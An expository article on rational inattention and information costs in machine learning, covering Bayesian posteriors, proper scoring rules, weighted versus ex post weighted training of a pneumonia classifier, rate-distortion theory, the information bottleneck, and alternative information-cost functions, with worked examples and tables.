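# What learning systems choose to represent when information is costly and the training objective differs from the goal

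## Information, beliefs and losses: the terms needed

A machine-learning system learns by adjusting itself to lower a numerical penalty, called its loss. It never extracts everything in its data. Two X-rays differ in countless ways, but only some of those differences affect the system's predictions, because data, computing time and the size of the system are all limited. The choice of loss helps determine which ones. Since 2022, economists have studied this using rational inattention, a theory first developed to model people who cannot attend to everything.

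When a neural network reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, a false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a missed case can be fatal. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) suppose, for illustration, that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers could use this ratio in two ways. In weighted training, they multiply the penalty on pneumonia cases by 99 during training. In ex post weighting, they train with an ordinary loss and apply the 99 only afterwards, when they turn the network's probabilities into diagnoses. Engineers often choose weighted training, but Autor and colleagues found that it can backfire.

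### Beliefs and signals

The state is the fact that a learner does not know, here whether the patient has pneumonia. The prior is the probability of each state before any evidence arrives. A signal is anything whose value depends, perhaps only loosely, on the state, such as a blood test, an X-ray or the output of a network. The posterior is the probability of each state after the learner sees the signal.

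Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a condition that 1% of people have and a test that is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, 95 of the 100 with the condition test positive, as do 495 of the 9,900 without it. Only 95 of the 590 people who test positive have the condition, so the posterior probability of having it after a positive test is about 16%. After a negative test, it is 5 in 9,410, or roughly 0.05%.

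These two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to exactly 1%, the prior. They must, because the test sorts people into two groups without making anyone ill or well, so the groups together still contain 100 ill people. Liang also makes the point by asking why, if you expect new information to change your mind in a particular direction, you have not changed it already. Conversely, some signal can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior. Economists can therefore describe what a learner has learned by its posterior distribution alone, meaning the beliefs it ends up with and how often it ends up with each.

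Suppose a doctor's posterior probability that a patient is ill is $q$, and that a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99. Treating the patient has an expected loss of $1-q$, and not treating has an expected loss of $99q$. These are equal at $q = 0.01$, so the doctor should treat when $q$ is above 0.01. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general threshold as the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

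### When one signal is better than another

Another of Liang's examples has two equally likely states and a signal that is right three times out of four. The signal could be one reading of an X-ray in a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia. After one reading, the doctor's posterior probability of pneumonia is 75% or 25%, equally often. With a second, independent reading of the same quality, the posterior is 90% if both readings point to pneumonia and 10% if both point away from it; each happens 5 times in 16. In the remaining 6 cases the readings disagree and the posterior returns to 50%. The average posterior is still 50%, but the posteriors are more spread out than after one reading.

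The table gives the average loss per patient for each set of beliefs, assuming the doctor acts on them as well as possible and a false alarm has a loss of 1.

| Cost of a miss | No reading | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the two errors have equal losses, the second reading adds nothing. When a miss has 4 times the loss of an unnecessary treatment, the threshold falls to 20%. The first reading alone is then useless, because even its lower posterior, 25%, is above the threshold. The second reading brings some patients down to 10%, so the doctor can leave them untreated. At 99 to 1, no posterior falls below the threshold, so the doctor treats everyone whatever the readings show. The second reading doesn't make the result worse in any row.

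The expected payoff of any single action is a straight line when plotted against the belief $q$. A doctor who picks the best action at each belief gets the payoff on the upper edge of these lines, which is convex, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards. The second reading splits a belief of 75% into 90% with probability 5/8 and 50% with probability 3/8, which average to 75%. Because the edge is convex, the weighted average of the payoffs at 90% and 50% is at least the payoff at 75%. Gans uses this argument to show that more dispersed posteriors with the same mean are at least as good for any decision maker who maximises expected payoff.

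The statistician David Blackwell gave the general result in 1951. One signal ranks above another in Blackwell's order if it is at least as valuable in every decision problem. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) summarises his theorem, this happens exactly when adding noise to the better signal can produce the worse one. For example, two readings rank above one because forgetting the second leaves only the first. Liang proves that the same ranking appears in the posteriors. If $Q$ is the random posterior under the better signal and $Q'$ under the worse, then $E[\varphi(Q)] \ge E[\varphi(Q')]$ for every convex function $\varphi$, a relation called the convex order. With two outcomes, a belief is a single number, so the comparison is between two distributions on the line from 0 to 1.

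Many pairs of signals can't be ranked, because neither is better for every user. Suppose one test rules pneumonia out for a quarter of patients and leaves the rest with a 2/3 probability of having it, while another confirms it for a quarter and leaves the rest with a probability of 1/3. The probabilities from both tests have the same mean, 1/2, and the same variance. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, the first test is better, with an average loss of 0.25 against 0.50. If those losses are swapped, the second is better by the same margin. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which novices classified images of blood cells, notes that two sets of human probability judgments can likewise have identical scores for discrimination and still support opposite decisions at different thresholds. So a measure of how much a system has learned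 does not always hold for every user.

### Entropy and mutual information

A single number for the amount learned is still useful, and the usual one comes from information theory. The entropy of a belief measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is zero when the learner is certain and highest at 50%, where it equals 0.693 nats. It is 0.562 nats at 75% and 0.325 nats at 90%.

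The mutual information between a signal and the state is the average amount by which the signal lowers entropy. One reading of the X-ray lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.562, a mutual information of 0.131. Two readings lower it to 0.463, a mutual information of 0.230, so the second reading adds less than the first. A single result can still raise entropy, as when a positive result in the test for the rare condition moves the doctor's belief from 1% to 16% and leaves the doctor more uncertain.

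### Losses and honest reports

A loss takes a prediction and the actual outcome and returns a penalty. Classification networks commonly use the logarithmic loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to that outcome. A network that gives pneumonia a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 if the patient has it and 2.303 if not.

Cross-entropy is the expected value of this loss. If the true probability is $q$ and the network reports $p$, it is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. When the true probability is 75%, reporting 75% gives 0.562, reporting 90% gives 0.655 and reporting 50% gives 0.693. The loss is proper because the honest report gives the lowest expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast achieves the best expected score. The Brier score, $(p-y)^2$ with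 $y$ equal to 1 or 0, dates from 1950 and is also strictly proper. In the same example, its expected value is 0.1875 for an honest 75% and 0.21 for an exaggerated 90%.

Weighted cross-entropy does not have the property. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, the report that minimises the expected loss is

$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

A true probability of 1% gives a report of 50%, and the 16% that followed a positive test gives a report of 95%. The reports are inflated on purpose, so that the usual cut-off of 50% corresponds to the doctor's threshold of 1%.

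The Bayes risk of a loss is the lowest expected loss achievable at a given belief $q$. For cross-entropy it is the entropy (0.562 at a belief of 75%), and for the Brier score it is $q(1-q)$ (0.1875 at the same belief). Both curves bend downwards, so spreading beliefs out lowers the average Bayes risk. Under cross-entropy, this average is 0.693 with no reading, 0.562 with one and 0.463 with two. The more sharply the curve bends at a belief, the more the loss falls when a learner makes finer distinctions there.

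A poor score can therefore have two separate causes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the expected value of any proper loss into calibration error, which comes from misreporting what one knows, and refinement error, which is the average Bayes risk of the information that the predictions carry. Suppose a network has learned as much as one reading contains, but reports 90% and 10% where the true rates are 75% and 25%. Its cross-entropy is 0.655, of which 0.562 is refinement error and 0.092 is calibration error (rounded). Relabelling the outputs removes the calibration error, but no later change to them can remove the refinement error. Conversely, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of the event can be perfectly calibrated while providing no information about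 individual cases.

### What a network represents

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the last step produces a probability for each class. Adjustable numbers called parameters control every step. Training sets them by gradient descent. A program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower that loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats with another batch, often many thousands of times. This loop has no separate steps for forming a posterior and then choosing what to report. Autor and colleagues say that their two-step description is an "as if" model.

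The word "representation" has two meanings in this setting. In the first, it is the information that the network's outputs carry. Autor and colleagues define it precisely: collect all the cases that received the same output $P$ and look at how often each class occurred among them. The resulting frequencies,

$$Q_y = \mathbb{P}(Y = y \mid P),$$

are what the network has learned, in their sense. In the example just given, the outputs are 90% and 10% but $Q$ is 75% and 25%. The definition works however distorted the outputs are, which matters because weighted training distorts them by design. When economists speak of a network's beliefs they mean $Q$, and the term implies nothing about a mind.

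In the second meaning, a representation is the set of features in the hidden layers, the intermediate lists of numbers between the input and the output. The two meanings can differ because a layer can hold information that the output does not reveal. For example, a network's last hidden layer might have one number that tracks cloudiness in the lungs and another that tracks heart size, while its pneumonia output depends only on the first. Heart size then cannot be read off the output, but an engineer could still use it by attaching a new output to the same layer. The outputs cannot contain information about the image that the layer lacks, because the network computes them from the layer.

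So a network's hidden layers can hold information that its outputs do not show, and anyone who claims that information was lost has to specify where. Gans warns that if training leaves high-risk and low-risk patients with nearly the same score, no later cut-off on that score can tell them apart. This is correct about the outputs, but a rule that used the hidden layers might still separate the two groups. Autor and colleagues mention that possibility as an extension of their framework.

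### Training objective, evaluation objective, goal

Three things in the pneumonia case are easy to confuse. The training objective is the loss that gradient descent lowers, perhaps ordinary cross-entropy. The evaluation objective is what the engineers compute afterwards on X-rays the network has not seen, such as the loss with the 99-to-1 weights. Both stand in for the actual goal, which is to keep harm to patients as low as possible. Even a well-chosen evaluation only approximates that goal, since somebody had to assign a number to the harm of a missed diagnosis.

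With unlimited learning, the choice among proper losses would matter little, because the true probabilities minimise all of them. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. Consider two calibrated networks in the clinic where half the patients are ill. One gives every patient a 75% or 25% probability of illness. The other identifies with certainty whether 22% of patients are ill or healthy, and gives everyone else a probability of 50%. The first network has the lower Brier score (0.1875 against 0.195), but the second has the lower cross-entropy (0.541 against 0.562).

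Autor and colleagues separate choosing (turning beliefs into outputs) from learning (forming informative beliefs). If the beliefs are fixed, the 99-to-1 ratio affects only choosing, and engineers can apply it during training or afterwards with the same result. Gans shows that the same patients then go for treatment whether the report is weighted with a cut-off of 50% or unweighted with a cut-off of 1%. If weighted training leaves patients better or worse off than a correctly applied later adjustment, the weights must have changed what the network learned.

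## What a learner represents when information has a price

The doctor in the earlier examples had to take each reading as it came. In a rational-inattention problem, the learner designs its own signal and pays more for a more informative one. The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory to explain why people and firms react slowly to news that anyone can look up. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, supposed that actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity, which caps the mutual information between events and actions. Later work often replaces the cap with a price. The learner then chooses a signal to maximise

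$$E[\text{payoff}] - \lambda\, I(\text{signal};\text{state}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\lambda$ is the price of one nat, in the same units as the payoff. Nothing else restricts the signal. The learner can ask any question about the state and get an answer of any accuracy, provided that it pays.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives one reason for this measure of cost, which is that mutual information is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions a learner needs to ask. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) limits the argument to freely available information that goes unused because people can process only so much. Stepping outside to see if it is raining and running a clinical trial each yield one bit if the answer is 50–50 in advance, but their costs do not depend on the number of bits. A network reading an X-ray is close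 to Sims's case because it receives every pixel but can extract only so much. Collecting more labelled X-rays is closer to running the trial.

### From signals to a choice rule

Let $\pi(s)$ be the prior probability of state $s$, and let $u(a,s)$ be the payoff from action $a$ in that state. Matějka and McKay begin by removing the signal from the problem. If two signals both lead the doctor to treat, merging them changes no decision and therefore no payoff, but it makes the signal less informative and so reduces the information cost. An optimal learner therefore has at most one signal, and one posterior, for each action it takes. Its strategy can be described by $P(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking each action in each state.

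Write $P(a)$ for how often the learner takes action $a$ overall. It then maximises

$$\sum_s \pi(s) \sum_a P(a \mid s)\left[u(a,s) - \lambda \ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between actions and states. It is zero if the learner behaves the same way in every state, and it grows as the learner's actions depend more on the state.

Now suppose the learner makes action $a$ slightly more likely in state $s$. Per unit of probability, it gains $u(a,s)$ and pays an extra $\lambda \ln [P(a \mid s)/P(a)]$. (Differentiating the logarithms produces two further terms, which cancel.) At the optimum, the learner cannot gain by moving probability from one action to another within a state, so the gain minus the extra cost must be equal for all the actions it takes there. Call the common value $m(s)$:

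$$u(a,s) - \lambda \ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)} = m(s).$$

Solving for $P(a \mid s)$ gives $P(a)\,e^{(u(a,s)-m(s))/\lambda}$. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, which determines $m(s)$ and leaves

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\lambda}}.$$

The learner starts from $P(a)$, how often it takes each action overall, and shifts probability towards the actions with higher reward in the current state. When information costs little, this shift is strong and the learner nearly always picks the best action, but as the cost rises it mostly follows $P(a)$. If all the actions look alike in advance, the $P(a)$ are equal and cancel, and the rule becomes the logit model that economists commonly use for choices. This is also the softmax function that classification networks use to turn scores into probabilities.

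The habits are part of the solution too. Matějka and McKay substitute the rule back into the objective and find that the best $P(a)$ maximise $\lambda \sum_s \pi(s) \ln \sum_a P(a) e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}$. The choice rule alone does not identify them, because a learner that always takes the same action satisfies it, however bad the action. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supply the missing condition. For every available action $a$,

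$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,\frac{e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\lambda}} \le 1,$$

with equality for each action that the learner sometimes takes. If the left side exceeds one for an action, the learner should take that action more often.

### Two states

Suppose the learner must say whether a patient has pneumonia, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let the price of information be $\lambda = 1$. The choice rule and Bayes' rule together imply that pneumonia is $e$ (about 2.718) times as probable after the answer "pneumonia" as after "healthy", and that health is $e$ times as probable after "healthy" as after "pneumonia". Only one pair of posteriors satisfies both conditions. The probability of pneumonia must be $e/(1+e) = 0.731$ after "pneumonia" and $1/(1+e) = 0.269$ after "healthy".

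The prior does not appear in that calculation. It affects only how often the learner reaches each posterior, since the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior.

| Prior | Share of cases ending at 0.731 | Information (nats) | Payoff minus cost | Payoff without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 72% | 0.091 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
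| 0.7 | 93% | 0.029 | 0.702 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | none | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

At a prior of 0.8, no mixture of 0.731 and 0.269 averages to the prior, so the learner acquires no information and always answers "pneumonia". The condition from Caplin and colleagues confirms this, since its left side for the unused answer "healthy" is $0.8/e + 0.2e = 0.84$, which is below one. At a prior of 0.7, the left side would be 1.07, so never answering "healthy" would be a mistake.

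A test with a fixed accuracy of 73.1% also produces posteriors of 0.731 and 0.269 at a prior of 0.5, but at a prior of 0.6 they become 0.803 and 0.356. The rationally inattentive learner keeps its posteriors the same by changing the test as pneumonia becomes more common. At a prior of 0.6, it recognises 87% of the ill patients and only 52% of the healthy ones. Researchers can check for this difference by changing how common a condition is and seeing whether the posteriors move.

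Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, and spreads the posteriors to 0.881 and 0.119. A learner with a fixed capacity could not respond this way, because it already uses all of its capacity. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula still describes such a learner within any one problem, if $\lambda$ stands for the extra payoff that a little more capacity would bring. The two versions give different results only when the problem changes.

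### Distinctions the learner drops

In the choice rule, the state matters only through the differences between the payoffs of the available actions. If bacterial and viral pneumonia call for the same treatment and respond to it equally well, the learner's signal carries no information about which one the patient has. The learner also ignores any complication that harms the patient equally whatever the doctor does, because the harm multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor.

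This prediction depends on using mutual information as the cost. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, describe it as a well-known limitation that states matter only through their payoffs. For example, telling apart two almost identical X-rays costs no more than telling apart two that look nothing alike, if they are equally likely and the payoffs are the same. Economists have proposed other costs partly for this reason.

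Learning also starts and stops at sharp price thresholds. With a prior of 0.8 in the pneumonia problem, the learner acquires no information until $\lambda$ falls below 0.72. Just below that price, it acquires very little. Its belief stays close to 80% for nearly all patients, but a rare signal moves it straight to about 20%, low enough to change the answer. With a prior of 1%, the price must fall below 0.22 before the learner tries to find the ill patients. If both errors are equally bad, the learner may therefore never look for a rare condition.

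With more than two actions, the learner can ignore some of them. Suppose a scan shows exactly one of three conditions, with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the learner again earns 1 for naming the right one. Caplin and colleagues solve problems of this type exactly. In their solution, at a price of $\lambda = 1$, the learner names the most common condition 77% of the time, the 30% condition 23% of the time, and the 20% condition never. Each answer is right 58% of the times the learner gives it. After either answer the rarest condition still has a probability of 20%, so the learner has found out nothing about it. The learner names the rarest condition only when $\lambda$ is below 0.91, and when $\lambda$ is above 1.96 it names the most common condition every time. Most statistical models of choice give every option at least a small probability, so Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in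 *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, treat these zeros as a distinctive feature of the theory.

Whether an action is worth considering can depend on what else is available. Matějka and McKay construct a case in which adding an option makes an old one more popular. Suppose there are two states, the first with a probability of 70%, and $\lambda = 1$. A safe option yields 0.5 in both states, and a risky option yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The learner always takes the safe option and learns nothing. Now add an option that yields 3 in the first state and −3 in the second. Knowing the state is now valuable enough that the learner acquires information. It takes the new option about 70% of the time and, because it now knows when the second state is likely, takes the risky option the other 30%. It never takes the safe option. One high-stakes decision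 can therefore determine what the learner knows when it makes the others.

These gaps can remain even when the learner can choose any number on a scale, such as a price or a dose. Jung, Kim and colleagues found in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* that a limit on capacity can lead people to use only discrete values.

### Several quantities at once

So far the learner has been choosing among a few actions. In another standard case, it estimates several quantities, each with a normal (bell-shaped) prior, and loses an amount proportional to the square of each error. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, solves this case in full. When the quantities are independent, learning about one of them reduces its variance from $\sigma^2$ to some lower value $v$, which uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/v)$ bits.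 One bit therefore cuts the variance to a quarter. (A bit is 0.693 nats.)

Suppose there are three such quantities, each with a prior variance of 1, and the loss weights their squared errors by 8, 2 and 0.5. With no information, the expected losses are 8, 2 and 0.5. The table shows how the learner should divide a fixed number of bits among the three quantities.

| Budget | First quantity | Second quantity | Third quantity | Total expected loss |
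|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The learner uses the first bit entirely on the first quantity, which reduces its loss from 8 to 2. That equals the second quantity's loss, so the learner splits further bits evenly between the two until both losses reach 0.5. The third quantity receives bits only after that. With a budget of two bits, this allocation leaves a total loss of 2.5, while an even split among all three quantities would leave 4.17. Engineers call this solution reverse water-filling. The learner lowers a common level, as if draining a tank, reducing every loss above the level to match it and leaving lower losses unchanged.

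A learner that faces a price per nat uses the same rule with the level fixed at $\lambda/2$, but it responds differently from a learner with a fixed budget when the weights change. Suppose the first weight rises from 8 to 32. A learner with a budget of two bits now uses both on the first quantity, and its information about the second drops from half a bit to zero. A learner whose fixed price had previously led it to the same two-bit allocation adds one bit about the first quantity and keeps half a bit about the second. Emphasising one kind of error therefore reduces other learning if capacity is fixed, but need not do so if the learner can acquire more information.

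When the quantities are correlated, or the loss depends on a combination of them, the learner applies the rule to combinations. If only the sum of two quantities matters, it tracks the sum and does not learn either one separately. *Multivariate Rational Inattention* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2022) extends the method to problems that unfold over time and gives a general version of the water-filling formula that finds the right combinations from the correlations and the losses. An engineer who looked for a separate record of each input might conclude that the learner had failed to learn something, even though the goal did not require those records.

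The simple formulas depend on squared loss. Sims (2006) studies a saving problem in which a person chooses how much to spend without knowing exactly how much they have. With logarithmic utility, their optimal beliefs about their wealth have a long upper tail. With linear utility and a preference for spending now, they use information only to avoid spending more than they have, not to match spending more closely to wealth.

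### Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck

Engineers worked on nearly the same problem long before economists did. In 1959, Claude Shannon set out rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to describe a source, such as a photograph, while keeping the average error of the reconstruction below some limit. The rationally inattentive learner faces the same trade-off if the reconstruction is the action and the error is the negative of the payoff. Matějka and McKay credit Shannon with deriving the logit formula in this setting, for the case where all the options look alike in advance.

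The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972, solves both problems. It starts with a guess for the habits $P(a)$, uses the choice rule to compute $P(a \mid s)$, averages those probabilities over the states to get new habits, and repeats. Caplin and colleagues show that each round multiplies $P(a)$ by the left side of their condition, so $P(a)$ grows when that value is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it stays below 1. In the pneumonia problem with a prior of 0.6, a starting guess of 50% for the answer "pneumonia" becomes 54.6%, then 58.2%, and eventually 71.6%, the share in the table above. With a prior of 0.8, the same guess becomes 63.9%, then 74.1%, and approaches 100%.

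Researchers are still extending this shared mathematics. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, removes the restriction to a finite list of actions and rederives the main results from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to match one distribution to another. *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states* (2024) offers a similar algorithm for an organism or machine that makes a sequence of decisions and must limit what it remembers.

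The information bottleneck brings the same trade-off closer to machine learning. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999). A system receives an input $X$, such as an X-ray, and must summarise it as $T$ in order to predict a target $Y$, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. It chooses the summary to minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

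The first term penalises everything that the summary retains about the image, and the second rewards what it retains about the diagnosis. The solution has the same form as the choice rule:

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{P(t)\,e^{-\beta D(x,t)}}{\sum_{t'} P(t')\,e^{-\beta D(x,t')}}.$$

Here $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, and $-D(x,t)$ replaces the payoff. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra logarithmic loss from predicting $Y$ with the summary $t$ instead of the full image $x$. The bottleneck is therefore a rational-inattention problem in which the state is the image, the action is a probability forecast, and the payoff is the negative of the logarithmic loss. To solve it, each round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a third step that updates the forecast attached to each summary, because the forecasts change as the summaries do. The algorithm can converge to a suboptimal solution.

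The information bottleneck defines relevance by a chosen target variable. Rational inattention defines it by payoffs, which can treat some errors about the same target as worse than others. For example, suppose one group of patients has a 5% risk of pneumonia and another has a 16% risk. A doctor for whom a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would treat both groups, so a learner with those payoffs would not use any information to tell them apart. A learner trained with the bottleneck objective would benefit from telling them apart, because the distinction improves its prediction of who is ill.

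### The dispute over compression in deep networks

The bottleneck describes an ideal summary, but ordinary training doesn't require a network to produce one. The loss rewards accurate predictions and has no penalty for extra information in the hidden layers. Nevertheless, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks compress their inputs. They trained small networks to classify patterns of 12 binary inputs, and estimated the mutual information between each layer and both the input and the correct label by sorting each unit's activity into 30 bins. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and argued that it explains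 why networks do well on new examples.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2018) challenged each part of this account in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They reproduced the compression in networks whose units use the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. Training increases the weights, which pushes the units' activity towards these two extremes. The activity then falls into only a few bins, so the estimated information drops. The compression did not appear in networks of rectified linear units, which have no upper limit and are far more common in practice. Tanh networks showed the same compression when trained on the whole dataset at once instead of in random batches, so randomness was not the cause. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks did well on new examples without compressing, while others compressed and did badly.

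One of their results is closer to what rational inattention would predict. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input increased. This loss happened as the network learned the task, not in a separate phase.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) identified a problem with the measurement in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. The activity of a layer without added noise usually determines the layer's input exactly, so the true mutual information between the two is constant throughout training, or infinite if the inputs are continuous. A falling estimate from binned activity must therefore reflect something else. When they added noise to the units to make the quantity meaningful, they traced compression to clustering, in which the layer's activity becomes increasingly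 similar for inputs of the same class. Clustering is a real change in the features, but sufficiently precise measurements of the layer could still recover the differences between those inputs.

Stephan Lorenzen, Christian Igel and Mads Nielsen (2022) trained networks whose units can take only a limited number of values in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*, so they could compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but whether the hidden layers did so depended on the type of unit. So the original observation was not merely an artefact of binning, and Saxe and colleagues were right that it does not hold for networks in general. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that a network's errors on new data have a tighter upper bound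 when its hidden layers retain less irrelevant information about the input. This bound is a reason to want compression, but it does not imply that ordinary training will produce it.

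## How the form of the cost changes what is learned

A mutual information cost does not depend on how similar two states are, and it fixes how strongly a learner responds to rewards. Real learners may differ in both respects, and economists have proposed other costs that relax one or both of these properties.

One task shows the differences. A screen shows 100 dots, some red and the rest blue. The number of red dots is equally likely to be 49 or 51 in the hard version, and 30 or 70 in the easy version. The learner earns 1 for naming the right number and 0 otherwise. With a mutual-information cost weighted by $\lambda = 1$, the learner is right 73% of the time in both versions, just as in the pneumonia problem with a prior of 50%.

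The prediction looks stranger when the learner must say which colour of dot is more common and the screen can show any number of red dots from 30 to 70 except 50, all equally likely. The learner answers "red" 27% of the time when 49 dots are red and 73% of the time when 51 are. The exact number otherwise makes no difference, so the learner is no more accurate with 70 red dots than with 51. Bloedel and colleagues consider such sharp jumps one of the unrealistic predictions of a mutual-information cost.

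The response to rewards follows from the choice rule. Let $q_a(s)$ be the posterior probability of state $s$ after action $a$. Dividing the rule for one action by the rule for another gives

$$\frac{q_a(s)}{q_b(s)} = e^{(u(a,s)-u(b,s))/\lambda}.$$

If the payoff difference grows by $\lambda$, this ratio grows by a factor of $e$, whatever the initial difference. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) defines attention elasticity as the proportional change in the ratio per unit of payoff, with payoff measured in multiples of $\lambda$. Under mutual information, this elasticity always equals one. In the dots task, doubling the reward must therefore raise accuracy from 73% to 88%, and tripling it must raise accuracy to 95%.

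### Other ways to price information

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) keep the structure of mutual information but allow other measures of uncertainty in place of entropy. A posterior-separable cost has the form

$$C = \lambda\left(\sum_a P(a)\,T(q_a) - T(\pi)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the prior and $T$ is a convex function of beliefs. Setting $T$ to the negative of entropy gives mutual information. Another choice is $T(q) = -q(1-q)$, the negative of the Brier score's Bayes risk. The slope of entropy becomes infinite as a belief approaches 0 or 1, so the last step to certainty is never worth its price. The slope of $q(1-q)$ stays finite, and a large enough reward makes the learner certain. If $T$ is the same for every prior, all these costs share one prediction: the posteriors stay where they are when the prior changes a little, as they did in the pneumonia problem. Caplin, Dean and Leahy, and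 separately Denti (2022), worked out how to test for posterior-separable costs in data on people's choices.

Hébert and Woodford (2021) make similar states harder to tell apart. They sort the states into overlapping groups called neighbourhoods, $X_1, X_2, \dots$, and charge separately for what the learner finds out within each one:

$$C = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\pi(X_i)\,I_i.$$

Here $\pi(X_i)$ is the prior probability that the state is in neighbourhood $i$, and $I_i$ is the mutual information between the signal and the state, given that the state is in that neighbourhood. Suppose one neighbourhood contains every possible number of red dots and another contains only the numbers from 45 to 55. Telling 49 from 51 adds to the cost in both neighbourhoods, while telling 30 from 70 adds to it only in the first. This cost function therefore predicts more errors near 50.

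The log-likelihood-ratio cost of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023) compares how signals behave in each pair of states:

$$C = \sum_{s \ne t} \beta_{st}\, D(P_s \,\|\, P_t).$$

$P_s$ is the distribution of signals in state $s$, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta_{st}$ sets the difficulty of telling $s$ from $t$. For states on a scale, $\beta_{st}$ can be inversely proportional to the squared distance between them. Telling 49 from 51 then costs 400 times as much as telling 30 from 70 with the same accuracy. Repeating a measurement, such as reading an X-ray a second time, costs as much as the first measurement, whereas under mutual information it costs less. A constant cost per measurement suits cases like running another clinical trial.

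Csaba's own proposal leaves similarity aside and changes the response to rewards. It replaces mutual information with

$$I_\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln \sum_a \left(\sum_s \pi(s)\,P(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

which approaches mutual information as $\alpha$ approaches 1. With two equally likely states, certainty costs 0.693 nats for every $\alpha$, but the cost of partial information varies. An accuracy of 73% costs 0.058 nats at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.111 under mutual information and 0.194 at $\alpha = 2$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the learner therefore responds weakly to small rewards and strongly to large ones, and may pay for complete certainty. Below 1, the pattern reverses.

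The table compares these costs on the dots task. In each row, the price is set so that the learner is right 73% of the time in the hard version when the reward is 1. The neighbourhood row uses the two neighbourhoods described above, with equal prices.

| Cost | Easy version (30 or 70), reward 1 | Hard version (49 or 51), reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 73% | 88% |
| Posterior-separable, using $q(1-q)$ | 73% | 96% |
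| Neighbourhood-based | 88% | 88% |
| Log-likelihood-ratio | 99.9% | 85% |
| α-mutual information, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 73% | 84% |
| α-mutual information, $\alpha = 2$ | 73% | 100% |

An experimenter who used only the hard version with a single reward could not tell any of these learners apart. The neighbourhood result also depends on how the experimenter draws the neighbourhoods. If each small neighbourhood held just two consecutive numbers, such as 49 and 50, then 49 and 51 would never share one. If 49 and 51 were also the only possible numbers, the cost would be the same as mutual information.

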